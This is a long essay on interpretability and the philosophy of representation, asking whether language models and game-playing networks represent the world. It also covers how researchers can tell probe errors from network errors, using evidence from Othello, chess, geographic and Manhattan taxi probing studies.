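Some philosophers would deny that the internal states of most language models are supposed to represent the world. They appeal to teleosemantics, a family of theories, including Millikan's, that explain representation in terms of biological function. Routledge's *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)* (1998) notes that these theories are controversial because they make what an organism's present states represent depend on its history. For a network, the corresponding history is its training.

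*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) argues that language models have trouble meeting the requirement of a suitable selection history. It concludes that activations in pre-trained models, which are trained only to predict text, represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs, as expressed in text and in annotators' judgements of the outputs. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) goes further, holding that any beliefs these systems had, even after fine-tuning, would be about correlations between tokens.

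Whether an internal state is wrong often depends on what we take it to represent. Suppose most raters believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a fine-tuned model has learned to agree with them. The model's internal state is wrong if it is supposed to represent the world, but accurate if it is supposed to represent what most raters believe.

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant reaches a related conclusion without relying on selection. He thinks that norms of appropriate use determine what a model represents. Someone who uses a map of Lisbon to get around Brussels is misusing the map, but this doesn't make it an inaccurate map of Brussels. He argues that language models represent a class of appropriate texts, which their makers construct by, for example, filtering the training data and fine-tuning. A false sentence could belong to that class, in which case producing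 it would not be a misrepresentation. Ruyant's account is about whole models, so it doesn't by itself determine what particular activations are supposed to represent.

The best reply to the teleosemantic challenge accepts that a model's training history matters but describes that history differently. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from the ultimate functions that prediction serves. They argue that when raters reward truthful answers, training selects for agreement with the facts, so a model that answers falsely fails at one of its functions.

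In a later post about the paper's final version, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting sequences may be enough in formal domains such as board games. A network trained to predict legal moves may develop states that track the board because doing so improves its predictions. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) similarly claim that training language models satisfies the selection requirement, and they use an Othello network as a case study for other conditions on representation.

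The reply's appeal to fine-tuning is open to an objection. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, argues that language models get their connection to the world from human raters. Raters can only reward what they believe to be true, so when they are mistaken, training rewards the mistake. Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that people also depend on others for much of what they think about. Few of us have encountered enriched uranium, yet we can think about it. That seems a good defence of indirect connections in general, but it doesn't settle whether a state is supposed to represent the fact or the raters' belief when the two differ.

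The board-game part is stronger because the network learns from the game directly, without a rater. In games of random legal moves, the board and the rules determine which moves can come next, so tracking the board is a direct way to predict them. The board is therefore a reasonable candidate for what a state in such a network is supposed to represent. The Othello results show that there are other candidates, and evidence for the board has to come from the particular network.

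### Before calling a state an error

In the earlier bishop example, the network plays f1g2 and a probe reports a bishop on the empty square f1. Before calling this a misrepresentation, a researcher should do the following.

1. State the target. Here, the proposed target is whatever stands on f1 in the current position.
2. Give the evidence for it, both from the training games and from interventions on the state.
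3. Name the strongest rival, here the players' habit of moving from f1, and work out whether the state would be wrong about that too.
4. Compare the two in positions where they disagree. The record of f1 counts as an error only if the state usually follows the board there. If the results don't favour either target, the researcher should report the verdict for each.

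## Checking whether the probe or the network made the error

Once we have settled a representation's target, we know what would count as an error, but not whether one has occurred. If a probe reads "white bishop" for the empty square f1, the error may be only in the decoding. A probe can also give the right answer when the network's own record is wrong.

### How a probe is fitted

To fit a probe, a researcher runs the network on many games, records the activations h at one layer, and pairs each recording with a label, such as what actually stands on f1. If W is a linear probe's table of weights, and softmax is the function that turns its scores into probabilities, the probe's output is

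p = softmax(Wh).

Fitting adjusts W until the probabilities agree with the labels as closely as possible. For a quantity such as longitude, the usual method is least squares, which Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, use to read the positions of objects from a language model. If A holds the activations, one row for each example, and Y holds the true positions, the fitted weights are

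Ŵ = arg min ‖Y − AW‖²,

the table with the smallest total squared error.

The labels in both cases describe the world, because nobody has labels for what the network itself represents. A fitted probe therefore gives the best estimate of the world that a probe of its form can extract from those activations, and that estimate can be more or less accurate than the network's own representation.

A probe can make errors that the network doesn't for several reasons. A linear probe may have the wrong form for the way the network stores the information. The researcher may have chosen a layer where the information isn't available yet, or no longer is. The labels may divide the world differently from the way the network does. The coordinate system can also create apparent errors. Longitude jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the Pacific, so a network could correctly represent Fiji and Samoa as neighbours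 and still appear to be wrong, because a linear probe has to give them longitudes at opposite ends of the scale. There may also be too little data to train the probe. Karvonen's chess probes have 512 × 13 = 6,656 weights for each square, and some square contents, such as a white king on h8, are rare even in a large collection of games.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

The best-known decoding error, which Karvonen recounts, concerns Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer that predicts legal Othello moves. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced the network and used probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Non-linear probes did better than linear ones. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also used linear probes but changed the labels, using "mine" for the discs of the player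 about to move.

The table gives the percentage of squares that each probe classified correctly, at the first and seventh of the eight layers they tested.

| Probe | First layer | Seventh layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, on a network with random weights | 37.0 | 34.4 |
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2 | 74.8 |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 63.4 | 98.7 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9 | 99.6 |

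At the seventh layer, the linear black/white probe got about 16 of the 64 squares wrong on an average board. With the new labels, a linear probe on the same activations got about one square wrong in every four boards.

The reason is that colour depends on two things at once. Let m be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. If c is +1 for black and −1 for white, then

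c = m × t.

A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the activations, so if they contain m and t separately, it cannot compute the product of the two. A non-linear probe can multiply them, which explains why it recovered the colours.

The failed probe's score fits this explanation. Averaged over a full game, discs occupy slightly more than half the squares, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 73% of the time. The linear black/white probe never got above 75.0%, so it had apparently learned to distinguish empty squares from occupied ones but almost nothing about colour.

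The error came from combining a linear probe with black/white labels. Changing either the probe or the labels was enough to recover the board, but a researcher who stopped before trying either change might have concluded that the network did not represent which player owned each disc. Part of the evidence that the network itself uses the categories "mine" and "yours" is that some of its attention heads (the units that bring in information from earlier moves) attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's.

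Nanda and colleagues also edited the activations in 1,000 partial games. They added the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at every layer to flip one disc, then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. They counted an error for each illegal move the network predicted and each legal move it missed. The average was 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it. Edits based on the non-linear probe did about as well (0.12) but required several rounds of optimisation instead of a single addition.

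### When the probe corrects the network

A powerful probe can also hide a misrepresentation. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if the activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. In the bishop example, the activations might preserve the individual moves f1c4 and g2g3 while the network's record still has the bishop on f1. A large non-linear probe could in effect replay the moves and report that f1 is empty. The researcher would see a correct reading followed by an illegal move, conclude that the network had misused a correct record, and search the later layers for a fault that was in the record itself.

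Even a linear probe can correct the network's mistake if the mistake is regular. Suppose one direction in the activations carries the network's record of what is on f1, and another indicates that f1c4 has been played. If the record often fails to change after that move, fitting the probe to the true board will give the second direction enough weight to cancel the first, since that makes the probe more accurate.

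One precaution is to leave the suspect sequence of moves out of the games used for fitting, so that the probe isn't fitted to the mistake it might learn to correct. This is only a partial safeguard, because the network's record and the list of moves agree in ordinary games, and the probe may learn to rely on either.

### Why a probe squeezes a map towards its centre

Probes for places produce a distortion of their own. Let y be a city's true longitude and ŷ the longitude that the probe gives it. When a researcher fits a probe by least squares with a constant term, its errors, y − ŷ, are uncorrelated with ŷ. (If they were correlated, rescaling ŷ would reduce them.) It follows that Cov(y, ŷ) = Var(ŷ). The usual score for such a probe is R², the share of the variation in y that it accounts for, which is Var(ŷ)/Var(y). The slope of the line that best predicts ŷ from y is therefore

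Cov(y, ŷ)/Var(y) = Var(ŷ)/Var(y) = R².

At an R² of 0.8, the probe places cities that lie 50 degrees of longitude from the mean only 40 degrees from it, on average. The whole map looks squeezed towards its centre, even though the least-squares fit is correct. The shrinkage factor equals R² exactly for the cities used in fitting and approximately for new ones. Ridge regression, a common variant that penalises large weights, usually squeezes the map further.

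The probe can produce this squeeze even when the network's own map has none. Suppose the network stores each longitude with random noise added, and the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true longitudes. The network's stored value for a city at 50 degrees is then correct on average. But the best linear estimate of the true longitude is 0.8 times the stored value, so the probe places the city at 40 degrees on average, with an R² of 0.8 across all cities. Dividing the probe's outputs by 0.8 would correct the average positions but raise the mean squared error by a quarter.

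How far a probe pulls its estimates toward the centre depends on when and where the researcher takes the reading. In *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026) fitted ridge probes for latitude and longitude to networks that process photographs. R² reached 0.8 for landmarks and streets, and averaged above 0.4 for the larger models that had learned from both text and images. An R² of 0.4 would put our city at 20 degrees. When the researchers added a prompt asking for the coordinates, R² for landmarks rose as high as 0.88 in the Qwen model, which would put the city at 44 degrees. The prompt may well have changed what the network represented, but the apparent expansion of the map is not evidence that the network had previously stored the city too close to the centre.

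Researchers therefore need further evidence before they attribute a squeezed map to the network. They could check whether the squeeze is larger than R² implies, or whether the network's own answers put places too close together. Comparing the squeeze across regions is less helpful than it seems, because the probe will pull obscure cities towards the centre more strongly if the activations carry less information about them.

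### The order of the checks

Researchers can check in several ways whether a reading comes from the network or the probe. The table starts with the methods that need only recorded activations.

| Check | What a good result makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Control task | The probe memorised its labels | The probe worked out the answer by a rule |
| Untrained network | The score needs nothing from training | The network never uses the information |
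| Other probes and layers | The reading depends on one arbitrary choice | All the probes share the same wrong labels |
| Held-out regions | The probe learned separate facts about each region | The probe computed the answer in a way that works everywhere |
| The network's behaviour | The reading is unrelated to what the network does | A difficult position misled the probe and the network separately |

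### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

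A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A non-linear probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer barely improved the real score but gave the probe much more capacity to memorise. With only 10 hidden units, the probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 80.6% on the control.

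The less selective probe also labelled singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural much more often than the linear probe did. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the less selective probe was powerful enough to combine a sign of plurality with a sign of being a name. Someone who used only that probe might have mistakenly attributed these errors to ELMo.

The control has to test for the shortcut that the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studied language models' activations at successive points in a chain of reasoning. A probe might do well there just by detecting each activation's position in the chain, so one of the paper's controls gave all activations at the same position the same random label. For geography, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffled the true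 values among the examples, repeated the control ten times, and reported 1 − (probe error ÷ control error).

For a chess board, the shortcut might be familiar openings, and a control could pair each opening with a random arrangement of pieces. This would expose a probe that had memorised openings, but not one that replays the moves. Replaying them doesn't help with random arrangements, so that probe would do well on the real board and badly on the control, and would therefore appear selective. Control tasks thus offer little protection against the kind of probe most likely to hide the bishop error.

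Selectivity can mislead in other ways. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the network, and the probe scored 74.48% on a control task. That would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The study concluded that the probe may not be solely responsible for the control score, even when the labels are random.

As an alternative, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message is longer when the probe has to memorise the labels. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites an example in which accuracy was similar on the real task and the control (97.5% and 91.9%), but the message took 85 kilobits for the real task and 470 for the control.

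### Untrained networks

A network with random weights still passes on a scrambled version of its input, and a probe may be able to unscramble it. In Othello, probes on a random network got only about 35% of squares right, so the trained network is clearly different. The gap can be much smaller elsewhere. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) fitted probes to the language model BERT and to 100 copies with random weights. In one experiment, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random copies, though the results had looked stronger when compared with random guessing.

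Several random copies are better than one, since any single copy may do unusually well or badly. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found a similar problem with two other random controls, one that scrambled the labels and one that scrambled the probe's direction. Their scores differed more in spread than in average.

A probe can score about as well on an untrained network as on a trained one even when training contributed something. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word vectors. But its selectivity, which is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on randomly assigned ones, was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. The probe could more easily identify words from the untrained network's representations and memorise their tags, so the similar scores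 probably had different sources.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses another baseline, a "floor" based on surface cues such as spelling. If the spelling of place names predicts their location nearly as well as the activations do, the probe's score is weak evidence of an internal map.

### Other probes and other layers

If linear and non-linear probes agree, a researcher has less reason to worry about which type to use. Tehenan and colleagues found that linear probes identified relations such as "above" and "left" in a Llama model almost perfectly, and that non-linear probes did no better. If only the non-linear probe succeeds, the labels may be wrong, as in Othello, or the probe may be computing the feature itself instead of reading it from the network. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these two cases. A control task helps, and so does trying labels that fit the network's task better than the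 researcher's usual ones.

Some newer probes build in more structure. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, return to Othello-GPT, where the usual linear probe has a separate direction for each of the 192 combinations of square and content. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each possible content (mine, yours or empty). It converts the activations into a matrix B and scores each combination by

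score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f꜀.

All the combinations of square and content share the same parts. With 52 numbers for each square and 2 for each content, the probe reached 99% accuracy using 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for the linear probe. When Lee and colleagues compressed the linear probe to about the same size, its accuracy fell to 85%.

The learned square vectors also mirror the layout of the board. About 60% of each square's nearest neighbours among the vectors are its actual neighbours on the board. The probe could have created some of this structural correspondence. To measure this, Lee and colleagues replaced Othello-GPT's activations with random codes for the same boards, and the probe again reached 99% accuracy. The distances between rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in similarity between square vectors for Othello-GPT and 24% for the random codes. In a second baseline,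 where each square's content was random, these distances explained only 3%. So the statistics of Othello boards, together with the design of the probe, can produce a fair amount of board-like geometry without any network. Lee and colleagues don't claim that Othello-GPT stores the board in this form, and an oddity in the recovered geometry isn't necessarily an error in the network's representation of the board.

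The choice of layer can change a probe's result just as much. In the same Othello network, a probe for whether a square was empty was right 76.8% of the time just before the first attention step and 98.9% just after it. Information can also become harder to read in later layers. Locatelli and colleagues found that R² for location fell through the later layers of the Gemma model and sometimes became negative, which means the probe did worse than guessing the average location. The decline was much smaller when the model was asked for coordinates. A probe's failure is therefore only weak evidence that the network lacks the information. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes the consensus that such a failure shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at the chosen point.

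### Held-out regions

Researchers usually test a probe on randomly chosen examples left out of the fitting. This test is too easy for maps. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) describes a network that represents only which country each city is in. A probe fitted to true coordinates could learn where each country lies and place new cities near the right country's centre. It would do well on a random selection of cities because the fitting had included other cities from the same countries. The probe would have supplied the geometry, and it would fail to separate two cities in the same country because the network doesn't represent their locations, not because it represents them wrongly.

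Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out whole regions and tested the probe on them. *How High Is 0.6?* reran their probe for places in New York City on Llama-2-7B and got an R² of 0.218, almost identical to the published 0.219. On boroughs left out of the fitting, the original probes did only slightly better than chance. With an R² this low, a place 10 kilometres from the average position would appear only about 2 kilometres from it, so a bunched-up map of New York from these probes would be very weak evidence of how the network arranges the city.

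The same precaution works for other material. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studied whether language models can count the characters in words, and fitted its probes on none of the words used for testing. The probes couldn't succeed by memorising words, so the paper treats Hewitt and Liang's control tasks as unnecessary. In chess, a researcher could leave every game with the suspect sequence of moves, or every game from a particular opening, out of the fitting data.

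A probe's failure on held-out data is harder to interpret than a success. The network may lack a common map, or it may have one that the probe learned badly from the regions it was trained on. A linear fit that is accurate within the range of its training data can be very inaccurate outside that range.

### Whether the network behaves as the probe predicts

The most direct check is whether the probe's mistakes predict the network's. A researcher can compare all the positions in which f1 is empty but the probe returns "white bishop" with similar positions in which the probe returns "empty". If the network outputs moves from f1 more often in the first group, the probe has probably detected something that affects the network's moves. If the two groups don't differ, the mistake is more likely to be the probe's. The comparison should match positions for game length and recent moves, because a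 long or unusual game might cause errors in both the probe and the network for separate reasons.

An intervention can show whether the probe or the network made the error, but only when what the probe reads affects the network's output. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) compared Othello networks of different sizes and found that probes read the board from the first layer about equally well in all of them. In the one-layer network, however, editing the board did not affect the choice of move, so even a correctly diagnosed error in that board could not explain an illegal move. A four-layer network did respond to edits, much as the eight-layer one does.

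A failed edit doesn't prove that the probe misread the network. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) edited a 12-layer chess network's representation of the board and judged success by the probability that the network then gave to legal moves. Edits along the directions of linear probes succeeded 88% of the time. Edits using sparse autoencoders, which represent activations as combinations of a few features from a large set (here 12,288), succeeded only 41% of the time. Both methods edited the same network, so most of the extra failures must have come from the sparse autoencoder method.

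The effect of an edit also depends on its strength and on how many layers are edited. Davis and colleagues found that weak edits had little or no effect, while very strong ones made the network produce nonsense. Nanda and colleagues had to edit enough layers before Othello-GPT changed its predictions, possibly because information from the unedited layers survived. Before concluding that the probe is wrong, a researcher should therefore vary the strength and the layers, and check that the same kind of edit works in positions where the probe is known to be right.

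It remains unclear whether the probe or the network made some of the errors. Late in Othello games, the mine/yours probes become less accurate, and the network often identifies the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probe reads the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network tracks the board less well because it has an easier way to find legal moves, or developed the easier way because tracking the board is hard. The network still uses the board to some extent, since editing its board representation late in the game reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. But an error in the network's board at that stage may not affect the next move, in which case a legal move is no evidence that the board was right.

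## Telling a distorted representation from no representation

An internal state may match its target poorly even after a researcher has settled what the state is supposed to represent and checked the probe. The network may have a distorted representation of the domain, or it may have none, and the partial match may be an accident or a side effect of something else in the activations.

The definition of structural correspondence is all or nothing, so it doesn't separate a distorted representation from no representation. A street map with one invented street fails Artiga's two-way condition, and so does a random scribble. To call the street map slightly inaccurate, a theorist needs degrees of correspondence and a way to decide how inaccurate a map can be before it no longer counts as a map.

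### Accuracy, seriousness and effectiveness

In *More about Error*, Cummins replaces correctness with accuracy, which comes in degrees. He distinguishes accuracy from truth because attempts to grade truth usually turn into counting truths. A sentence either expresses a truth or it doesn't, but one map can represent its target, such as a town, more accurately than another does without being "more true".

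The size of an error also differs from its seriousness, which depends on how much the outcome relies on accuracy. A small error about a mushroom can be fatal. Someone who represents an object's mass by its weight may make a large error, but it does no harm if they only need to know which of two nearby objects has the greater mass.

Cummins uses "effectiveness" for how well a representation serves its purpose, taking into account the resources needed to use it. On a single page of an atlas, a map that omits some features and distorts others may be more effective than an accurate map that is too crowded to read. Cummins does not define accuracy as effectiveness, because we could then no longer say that accuracy often takes too many resources to be worth pursuing.

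Errors in a network's representation can also differ in both size and seriousness. A chess network that is wrong about one square out of 64 has made a small error. If the square holds a pawn on the far side of the board, the error may not affect the next few moves. If it holds the king, the network could misjudge the legality of almost any move. A network that tracks taxi routes might place the taxi ten blocks from its true position, which is a large error, yet the next turn it predicts will be legal if both intersections allow the same turns. Illegal outputs are therefore a better guide to how serious a network's errors are than to how large they are.

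### Five cities on a line

Suppose five cities, A to E, lie on a line from west to east, and a network gives each a position along some direction in its activations. The five cities make 10 pairs, and the number of pairs the network puts in the right order is a simple measure of its accuracy. A network that swaps the neighbours B and C gets 9 of the 10 right. This is a small error, and it becomes serious only when someone asks whether B or C is farther west.

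However, a network with no map would also put the cities in some order. In that case, we can treat the 120 possible orders as equally likely.

| Pairs in the right order | Orders that do at least this well | Share of the 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.8% |
| 9 | 5 | 4.2% |
| 8 | 14 | 11.7% |
| 7 | 29 | 24.2% |

A map with one pair in the wrong order barely passes the usual 5% test of statistical significance, and a map with two such pairs fails it. If the researcher doesn't know in advance which end of the direction is west, reversed orders also count as matches, so the share of random orders that match rises to 8.3% for at least nine pairs and 23.3% for at least eight.

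Fitting a probe to the five cities would make the problem worse. Some weighted sum of hundreds of activations will almost always put five cities in any order the researcher chooses, including the correct one. The count is informative only if the direction comes from elsewhere, such as a probe fitted to other cities.

The same degree of distortion is much easier to distinguish from chance in a larger domain. Ten cities make 45 pairs, and a random order has at least 36 of them right (80%, the same as 8 of the 10 pairs that five cities make) only about 0.8% of the time. It has at least 41 right about one time in 5,600. With only five cities, a researcher can't tell from the order alone whether the network has a distorted map or no map.

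### A fixed threshold of similarity

The simplest boundary is a fixed degree of similarity, below which a state doesn't count as a representation. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) comes close to using one. It examines the transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits, and looks for directions in the token embeddings (the numbers that stand for each token at the input) that track spatial coordinates. The best directions tracked them much better than those in an untrained network, where R² is about zero. But the paper calls the map poor because the network had learned roughly how positions were arranged without the fine detail. It considers a poor map a "deal breaker" for world models. It also says the map had "partially emerged", so the same result could support the view that the network has a rough map.

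Any particular threshold is hard to defend, partly because R² depends on how spread out the places are as well as on the size of the errors. Suppose a network's errors have a standard deviation of half a kilometre. For places spread over a city with a standard deviation of 5 kilometres, R² is 1 − 0.5²/5² = 0.99. For places in one neighbourhood, with a standard deviation of 1 kilometre, it is 0.75. With a threshold of 0.9, the network would represent the positions of places across the city but not within the neighbourhood, although its errors are the same size in both. That may be reasonable, since half a kilometre matters more in a neighbourhood, but then the standard depends on how the map is used.

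Setting a threshold also requires choosing which relation it applies to. An underground map, one of Artiga's standard examples of a structural representation, preserves the connections between stations but often badly distorts the distances. If the threshold applied to distances, many underground maps would fail to represent the railway at all.

### Better than chance or an untrained network

A researcher can require the match to exceed what chance or a network with random weights would produce, instead of choosing a numerical threshold. This is good practice when checking a probe, but it works less well for deciding whether a network has a representation at all.

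One problem is that an untrained network can score well above chance. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) measured how well features could be detected in the activations of three language models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84. Versions with random weights scored between 0.60 and 0.68, because random weights preserve some of the similarity among the inputs. A score of 0.65 would therefore be well above chance but within the range for untrained networks.

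Vision models show the same effect. In *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers* (2026), an untrained transformer given no explicit information about each image patch's position still scored about 0.57 to 0.64 on a measure of spatial structure. The paper attributes the score to the architecture and the images, and treats how the score changes from layer to layer as more informative than its size.

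An untrained network can even score higher than a trained one. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) measures how much of the variation in a vision model's activations comes from simple factors such as an object's position, scale and colour. On two sets of simple pictures, a version of DINOv3 with random weights scored much higher than the trained one. When a single object stands against a plain background, these factors already account for much of the variation in the pixels (84% in one set), and the untrained network evidently preserved much of that variation. Training presumably led the network to represent other things too, which would reduce these factors' share of the variation. The lower score is therefore not a good reason to conclude that training removed the network's representation of position.

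An imperfect match above the baseline isn't necessarily evidence of a distorted map, either. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studied a transformer on Sudoku puzzles and fitted 81 linear probes, each of which read the digit in one cell of the grid. The probes did significantly better than guessing but were not perfect. Further probes suggested that the network organises its information by larger parts of the puzzle's structure, and that its information about each cell is a combination of these. If so, the cell probes were imperfect because they tested for a different structure from the one the network uses, not because the network's record of the grid was distorted.

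With enough data, very slight matches also exceed the baseline. A correlation of 0.05 across 10,000 independent cases is about five standard errors from zero. Williams describes the match between language models' activations for colour words and the colours themselves as modest but statistically significant, so it is probably not a coincidence. But it could come from word statistics, so a researcher needs further evidence to show that the models represent the colours, even badly.

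### Success that depends on similarity

Williams quotes a condition from Lee and Calder (2023) that requires such evidence. The system must exploit a structural resemblance in some task, and its success must depend on how close the resemblance is. A bad map is then one whose errors affect the system's performance. The system should do better if a researcher improves the map and worse if the researcher distorts it further. If neither change has any effect, the system wasn't using it as a map for that task.

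Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, describe the dependence of success on similarity in terms of interventions. They adopt the philosopher James Woodward's theory, in which X causes Y if, in some circumstances, intervening on X alone would change Y. Here X is how similar the vehicle is to its target, and Y is the degree of success, such as how reliably a rat finds food in a maze without landmarks.

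This condition can help even with five cities. Suppose the network represents B and C in the wrong order. Swapping their positions should improve its answers about which is farther west, and swapping D and E should cause new mistakes. The evidence now comes from the network's answers to many questions, so it no longer matters that 5 of the 120 possible orders would have looked as good by chance.

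Gładziejewski and Miłkowski acknowledge that greater similarity doesn't always improve success. A very detailed representation takes more time and computation to use, and a statistical model that fits past data too closely predicts new data less well. They therefore claim only that success rises with similarity within a limited range. Above that range, a more accurate representation may be less effective, as with Cummins's crowded atlas page.

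Diagnosis is harder at the low end of the range. If a network has most of a city's streets in the wrong places, correcting one of them may not bring a taxi any closer to its destination. We would expect such an edit to have no effect whether the map is hopelessly distorted or absent. A larger edit might help, but one that rebuilds the whole map may give the network a map it never had. The condition therefore works best on moderately bad representations and is least decisive when a representation is so distorted that it is hard to tell from none at all.

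Success also has other causes. Beckmann and colleagues studied TaxiGPT, a set of transformers that predict a taxi's next turn in Manhattan from its origin, destination and turns so far. They trained a simple read-out to identify the taxi's current intersection from the activations, and counted an intersection as reliably decodable if the read-out was right at least 90% of the time. Two networks trained on random walks, which are wandering routes through the streets, did almost equally well on this measure, with 99.6% of intersections for the larger network and 99.7% for the smaller. Yet on long rides the smaller one stayed on real streets 96.7% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the larger. (The smaller network had been through its training data six times and the larger only once.)

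Better navigation therefore doesn't prove that a network has a better map. This doesn't refute Lee and Calder's condition, because two networks differ in many ways besides how similar their maps are to the environment. Researchers have to test the condition by editing a single network.

### Error as the exception

Another option is to count a state as an error only if it belongs to a scheme that is mostly accurate. On this view, a network that still records a bishop on f1 after it has moved is making an error only if its record of the board usually follows the game. If the record is usually wrong, the network doesn't represent the board at all. This fits how researchers use probes, since they would pay little attention to a strange reading for f1 from a probe that was usually wrong.

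But some representations are usually wrong. Cummins describes a field mouse that has to recognise hawks quickly, in a place where crows greatly outnumber them. Suppose 98 crows and 2 hawks fly over, and the mouse takes both hawks and 60 of the crows for hawks. Its "hawk" state is wrong 60 times out of 62, and its classifications overall are right only 40 times out of 100. A mouse that took every bird for a crow would be right 98 times, and probably wouldn't live long. The state still represents hawks if its function is to warn of them. (Cummins adds that the advantage belongs to the fast system as a whole. When a crow is overhead, mistaking it for a hawk just costs the mouse time and energy.)

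Forced errors, which no state in the scheme could avoid, cause a different problem. Cummins mentions Euclidean geometry, which has proved inadequate to represent the structure of physical space. Strictly speaking, it is usually wrong, although most of its errors are tiny, and we would still say it represents space. A defender could reply that "mostly accurate" means "mostly accurate enough", but that brings back the fixed threshold.

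The choice of threshold can make a large difference to how much of Manhattan a network counts as having learned. Beckmann and colleagues tested another of the smaller taxi networks as they trained it. After 3,000 updates to its weights, their read-out identified 21.8% of intersections at least nine times out of ten, but 80.4% at least half the time.

### Applying the proposals to Manhattan

Of these proposals, testing whether success depends on similarity seems the most useful, because it concerns how the network uses the match. It makes sense to compare the network with an untrained one first, since this can rule out many accidental matches without an intervention. The taxi networks show why a researcher needs both tests.

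Beckmann and colleagues averaged the larger random-walk network's activations for each intersection, then fitted a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from these averages. On held-out intersections, R² was 0.988 for both coordinates. For a network of the same design with random weights, it was 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude. The random network presumably does this well because rides through neighbouring intersections tend to share origins and destinations, which makes the intersections' average activations similar.

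If the boundary were an R² of 0.5, the random network would represent latitude but not longitude. Raising the boundary to 0.6 would remove this result, but our only reason to choose 0.6 is that we already know the network is untrained. Comparing the trained and random networks directly gives a more sensible answer, since training clearly produced most of the trained network's match.

Even so, an R² of 0.988 isn't enough to establish that the network represents latitude and longitude. Beckmann and colleagues say they haven't shown that it uses this spatial layout. It could choose legal turns by recognising each intersection and the streets that leave it, without using the distances between them. A nearly perfect map of coordinates could then be a by-product of learning the street network. Evidence that the network used the map would make a better case for a distorted representation, even if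 the R² were only 0.6.

The comparison between random walks and shortest paths bears more directly on whether a representation is absent. In the larger network trained on random walks, 99.6% of intersections could be reliably decoded, compared with 12.7% in a network trained on shortest paths. The comparison isn't clean, because the shortest-path network was much smaller (12 layers of 768 activations, against 48 layers of 1,600) and was trained on less data (about 0.12 billion tokens, against 4.74 billion).

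A network trained on noisy shortest paths is a better comparison because it is the same size as the larger random-walk network. Its figure was 17.1%. It also processed more tokens during training, about 8.4 billion including repeats, so neither its size nor the length of its training explains the gap. Its training set was smaller, at about 1.7 billion tokens, but the kind of route is still the most likely cause.

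Two further experiments suggest that the shortest-path network did represent the taxi's position, despite the 12.7% result. In one, the simple read-out, which compares the current activations with each intersection's average, identified the position 53.9% of the time, while a trained probe on the same network reached 92.3%. Much of the representation's apparent absence therefore came from the simple read-out's failure to detect it.

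Beckmann and colleagues also edited the activations to move the taxi's encoded position to a different intersection, then checked whether the network chose the turn that led to the goal from there. The shortest-path network did so in 26.8% of cases, compared with 3.8% without the edit. The random-walk networks did so in 82% to 87% of cases with the edit. The shortest-path network thus seems to have a weak representation of position that it uses inconsistently, rather than no representation at all.

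The trained probe's score of 92.3% probably overstates how good that representation is. Edits along the probe's directions succeeded 20.5% of the time, while edits based on the simple averages succeeded 35.5% of the time on the same test. The probe may be picking up some information about position that the network doesn't use.

The training record of the smaller random-walk network shows how gradually a map can appear.

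| Updates | Intersections reliably decodable | Long rides that stay on real streets |
|---|---|---|
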